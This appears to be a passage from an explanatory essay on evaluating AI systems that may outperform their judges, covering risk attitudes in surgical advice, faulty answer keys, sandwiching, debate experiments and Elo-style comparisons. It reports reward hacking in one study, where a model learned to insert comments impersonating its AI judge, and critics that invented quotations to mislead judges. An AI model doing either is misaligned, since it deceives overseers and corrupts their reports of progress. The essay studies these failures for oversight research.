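For patient A, the best result of surgery is 1 and the worst is −30. By expected utility, surgery is worth −30 + 0.98 × 31 = 0.38, so A should have it. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the 0.98 becomes 0.98² ≈ 0.96, and surgery is worth about −0.23. A patient with this attitude should have surgery only if a complication is less than about 24 times as bad as the benefit is good, whereas the limit under expected utility is 49 times.

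One objection is that a cautious patient can express the same attitude by calling a complication 60 times as bad instead of 30. This works for a single choice about surgery, but the Allais choices show that adjusting the utilities can't reproduce every cautious pattern. Buchak also thinks that how much someone dislikes an outcome is separate from how much risk of it they will accept.

Critics also point out real drawbacks of Buchak's theory. People who follow it will sometimes turn down free information, or make a plan and then want to abandon it when the time comes. Another common argument is that maximizing expected utility works out best in the long run. That argument is strong for an insurer with thousands of similar claims, but weak for a patient who will make this choice once and can't offset a damaged eye with other people's good results.

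Since the dispute is unresolved, an evaluator shouldn't mark advice as wrong just because it gives extra weight to the worst case. A consistency test based on the Allais choices would penalize advice for this. It is safer to use tests that both sides accept, such as checking that lowering the risk of a complication never makes surgery less attractive.

The adviser also has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. In "Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance" (2017), Buchak argues that someone who chooses for another person without knowing that person's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. An AI system that is talking to the patient can ask about the patient's attitude instead of assuming one.

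### Scoring two opposite answers

Suppose a patient says that a serious complication would be 30 times as bad as life without glasses would be good, and that they don't like gambling with their sight. Two advisers reply.

> I recommend the surgery. About 2 in 100 people with eyes like yours have a serious, lasting complication. You rate that as 30 times as bad as the benefit is good, and the surgery is worth the risk for anyone who rates it below 49. I assume your 30 already takes into account your dislike of gambling with your sight. You will probably still need reading glasses in middle age.

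> I recommend keeping your glasses. About 2 in 100 people with eyes like yours have a serious, lasting complication after surgery. On average, your figures favor surgery, but you don't like gambling with your sight, so I gave the worst case extra weight. You can have the operation later if you change your mind. You will probably need reading glasses in middle age either way.

An evaluator could give up to two points for each of the five checks. The last column shows the scores for the expert in Ought's example who recommended surgery because it would pay for itself over ten years.

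| | Have surgery | Keep glasses | Ought's expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Probabilities** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Omitted considerations** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Fit with the person's values** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Whether the conclusion follows** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | 8 | 9 | 2 |

The first adviser loses a point for not mentioning that the patient could wait. Both advisers lose a point for guessing what the patient's remark about gambling meant. The first treats it as part of the 30, as a defender of expected utility would, and the second treats it as a separate attitude to risk, as Buchak would. Ought's expert agrees with the first adviser about surgery but scores far lower for not mentioning complications or what the patient wants.

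The evaluator should also fail any answer that gets the risk seriously wrong, whatever else it gets right. On points alone, if the first adviser had put the risk at 2 in 1,000, the answer would have lost two points and still scored 6 out of 10, although a mistake that large could lead a patient to the wrong choice.

Either adviser could have earned the missing point for values by asking the patient for the highest risk of a serious complication they would accept. If the first adviser's reading is correct, the patient should say about 3.2%. If the second adviser's reading is correct, and the extra weight follows *r*(*p*) = *p*², the patient should say about 1.6%, so a 2% risk would be too high.

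## When the AI system knows more than its human judges

The evaluator who scored the two advisers on eye surgery knew the true risk of a complication. If an AI system noticed a danger that every surgeon on the panel had missed, its advice would look wrong to them. The evaluator could give credit for that advice only by checking it in a way that doesn't depend on the surgeons.

### Tasks a machine can check

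For some tasks, an evaluator can test the AI system's output directly by running the program, playing the game or measuring the electricity saved. Huyen calls this *functional correctness* in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. The evaluator doesn't need to be able to write the program or win the game.

Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether any person could have found the proof.

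On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations can break down, giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

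Nobody had solved the problem before, so the human baseline on it was zero, but AI systems can still be compared on such problems. If two systems attempt 20 problems that nobody has solved, and one solves three while the other solves nine, the second is ahead. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 could similarly be measured as higher than the median player's, because the game itself counts the moves.

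People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant. A proof checker would accept a proof about a fluid with an outside force or one without, but it can't determine which is more interesting or who deserves the credit. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, note that the announcement started a debate about how much people and machines had each contributed.

Testing code is less strict than checking a proof, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. A set of tests is a kind of answer key and can be wrong in the same way.

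### How a faulty key penalizes a better system

Suppose a panel answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The evaluator doesn't know which 20 are wrong and uses all 100 answers as the answer key.

| AI system | Truly right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 100 | 80 |
| **Right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the panel's** | 90 | 74 |
| **Shares 15 of the panel's 20 mistakes and makes 5 of its own** | 80 | 90 |
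| **Copies the panel** | 80 | 100 |

The perfect system loses a point for each of the panel's 20 mistakes, and two systems that are right less often beat it. If a system's accuracy is *a*, the key's is *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

expected score = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

The second term counts the questions on which the system and the panel are both wrong and therefore agree. With *q* = 0.8, the score is 0.2 + 0.6*a*, so a system that improves from 90% to 100% accuracy gains only 6 points. A developer could raise the score more by teaching the system the panel's mistakes than by making it more accurate.

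An evaluator can find some of these errors by having experts review the questions on which the system and the key disagree, as in the physics audit, ideally without telling them which answer came from the key. For the perfect system, this would find all 20 mistakes in the key. For the system in the third row, it would find only 5, so the evaluator should also review a sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree.

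Expert review works only if experts can recognize a better answer. Often they can, since following an argument is usually easier than finding it. But Huyen points out that checking gets harder as systems improve. Far fewer people can spot a mistake in PhD-level mathematics than in a first grader's arithmetic.

### When a wrong answer convinces the judge

A judge who can't check an answer may go by how convincing it sounds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an AI system learns from such a judge. They used competition mathematics to train a model about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right, and the first model earned a reward when the judge approved.

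The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions, but the share that were correct rose at first and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

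Without the answer key, the researchers would have seen only the rising approval, which looks just like improvement. Human judges might not fall for the same trick, but an evaluator who relies on their approval has the same difficulty telling whether a rise in approval reflects real improvement.

### Sandwiching

*Scalable oversight* means supervising an AI system that is better at the task than its supervisors. To test a method for it, researchers need judges who know less than the system and a way to check afterwards whether they were right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a task on which the system is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so that ordinary people can act as the judges and experts can check their answers. This design is called *sandwiching* because the system's ability lies between that of the two groups.

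The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the system, for example by questioning it or comparing its answers, but they can't consult experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result. If a method repeatedly works on the first attempt, there is some reason to trust it on tasks where no experts are available.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first trial. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects, or 100 questions about short stories. They had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on a chatbot that had the whole text but often made mistakes. People with the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points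 higher than they did without it.

The trial was small, with five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing too well unaided. On MMLU, that person scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The exclusion was reasonable because the design requires participants who lack the expertise, but it probably increased the measured benefit. The trial used existing answer keys instead of experts, so any mistakes in those keys would have counted against people who had reached the right answer.

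### Debate

In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, people chatted with the system. A more structured method is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. The three researchers expected honesty to win because it should be harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. Debate has the same purpose as factored evaluation.

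Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. The early results depended heavily on what the judge could see:

| | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irving and colleagues, 2018** | A program that sees 6 pixels of a handwritten digit | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% (debaters choose the pixels) |
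| **Michael and colleagues, 2023** | People who can't see the story in question | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| **Khan and colleagues, 2024** | People who can't see the story | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| **Khan and colleagues, 2024** | AI models that can't see the story | 48% (no help) | 76% |

In each of these experiments, the debaters could see something the judge couldn't, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters showing the judge the relevant passage or pixels. "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" (Kenton et al., 2024) found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. An AI system with more expertise than its judges is more like this second case, since the judges may have all the documents and still not understand them.

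More recent experiments have focused on that case. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. For the other two pairs, it made no difference.

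The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the training described above and rewarded it when the judge rejected a solution. The critic raised peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters when there are no correct answers to show when to stop training.

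The critic could also mislead the judge. When it could write at any length, it won almost every time by writing more, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI advisers work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, it improved the performance of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average but made the two stronger groups of judges slightly worse.

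### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. It reports five experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. In the main experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

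| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Consultancy** | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| **Debate, then a vote among several judges** | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| **Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence** | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and there was none after consultancy. But with two options, people who tossed a coin after the debate would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way and isn't clearly better than a coin toss. The 9-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be chance. The votes did better, but they reuse answers from the same experiments, so they aren't independent evidence.

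Participants were right more often when they were highly confident. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% reached the correct verdict after reading the debate. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. An evaluator could accept the high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to someone better informed, if such a person exists.

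Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All of these judges are well behind the best models of late 2026. Those newer models might check a debater's claims more carefully, but they would also face more capable debaters.

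### Testing debate where nobody has the answer

All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure whether debate made the judges more accurate. But people want to use debate on questions without known answers. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether their results carry over to those cases. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective truth to appeal to.

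Researchers can narrow the gap for factual questions. They could have judges use debates to make forecasts or diagnoses that nobody can check yet, then score them once the outcomes or biopsy results are known. The experts needed for sandwiching would also be more useful than an old answer key, because they could examine the debaters' arguments as well as the judges' verdicts.

Contested questions may never have a correct answer to score against. Two debaters could help a patient find out whether the risk of eye surgery is 2% or 20%, because one of them is wrong and the other can explain why. If they argue about how bad a complication would be for this patient, the patient may side with whoever tells the more moving story. An evaluator could test for this by having a stronger and a weaker AI system argue each side in turn. If the judges favor the stronger system whichever side it argues, the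 debate is measuring persuasiveness. If they favor the same position both times, they are at least responding to the position, although another panel might still reach a different view.

### Using an earlier AI system as the reference

When people can no longer provide a useful baseline, an evaluator can compare a new AI system with an older one. TasteVal did this when recent models had overtaken its experts, and chess-style Elo ratings do it for many systems at once. On that scale, a system rated *d* points above another has an expected score of

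1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. If each of four new models is 100 points above the one before, the last is 400 points above the original and should score 91% against it.

An AI reference doesn't get tired or need recruiting, and it can repeat a task hundreds of times under the same conditions. If the developer withdraws the reference model, an evaluator who has saved its answers can still use them for comparison. The scale also has no upper limit, so even long after every system has passed the best human, it can show whether progress is speeding up.

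The rating scale only ranks the systems against each other, so the highest-rated one might still give bad advice on surgery. Unless a machine checks the answers, a 100-point gain might only mean that the new system sounds more confident.

Adding up a series of comparisons can also go wrong. Suppose three systems get these marks on three equally important tasks, and the system that does better on more tasks wins each comparison.

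| | Coding | Writing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **System B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **System C** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose system A beats system B on coding and planning, B beats system C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and planning. An evaluator who tested only the first two pairs would wrongly conclude that A is better than C. One rating per system cannot describe all three results, so the evaluator should test new systems against several old ones and report the tasks separately.

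One of the old systems should also have a measured human baseline, so that the evaluator can convert the results into human terms, as TasteVal did. The conversion becomes less certain with every step away from the original human test.

### The Fields medalists' objection

Even when an answer can be checked perfectly, people can disagree about what counts as success. Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI systems can solve major open problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding, and that using famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

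Solving a famous math problem used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding, because people could rarely do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn the idea from a textbook. An AI system can produce a proof that contains no new idea and leads to none of this later work. A proof checker would accept both a proof that introduces a useful new method and one that runs to thousands of pages nobody can follow.

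Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding can't be separated from usefulness. People who lack understanding don't know which questions to ask, so they couldn't get what they need even from a machine that answers every question correctly.

Not all mathematicians rank the two goals in this order. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), who won a Fields Medal in 1998, agrees with much of the declaration. But he describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who want to understand in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong.

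Two further replies appeared together in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, spans thousands of pages and decades of work. Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists that understanding matters most, but objects that universities and journals were rewarding people for the number of results they publish long before AI companies adopted the same proxy.

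Doğan's criticism of the profession is fair, but it doesn't justify counting results as a proxy. If this was a poor measure of human mathematicians, it is a worse one for systems that can produce results much faster than people can absorb them. Nguyen's objection is stronger because it suggests that a proof can be valuable before anyone understands it. A verified theorem that nobody can explain can still be used in another proof.

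An evaluator could try to measure directly how much an AI system's proof helps people understand the mathematics. One group of mathematicians could study the proof while a similar group studied something else. Both groups could then attempt related problems, and a machine could check their solutions. This would show whether the proof had taught people anything, but mathematicians would still disagree about how much the result should count. If a system proved ten famous theorems in ways that nobody could follow, someone who only wants the theorems proved would rate it far above human level, while someone who wants to know why they are true would think it had achieved little.
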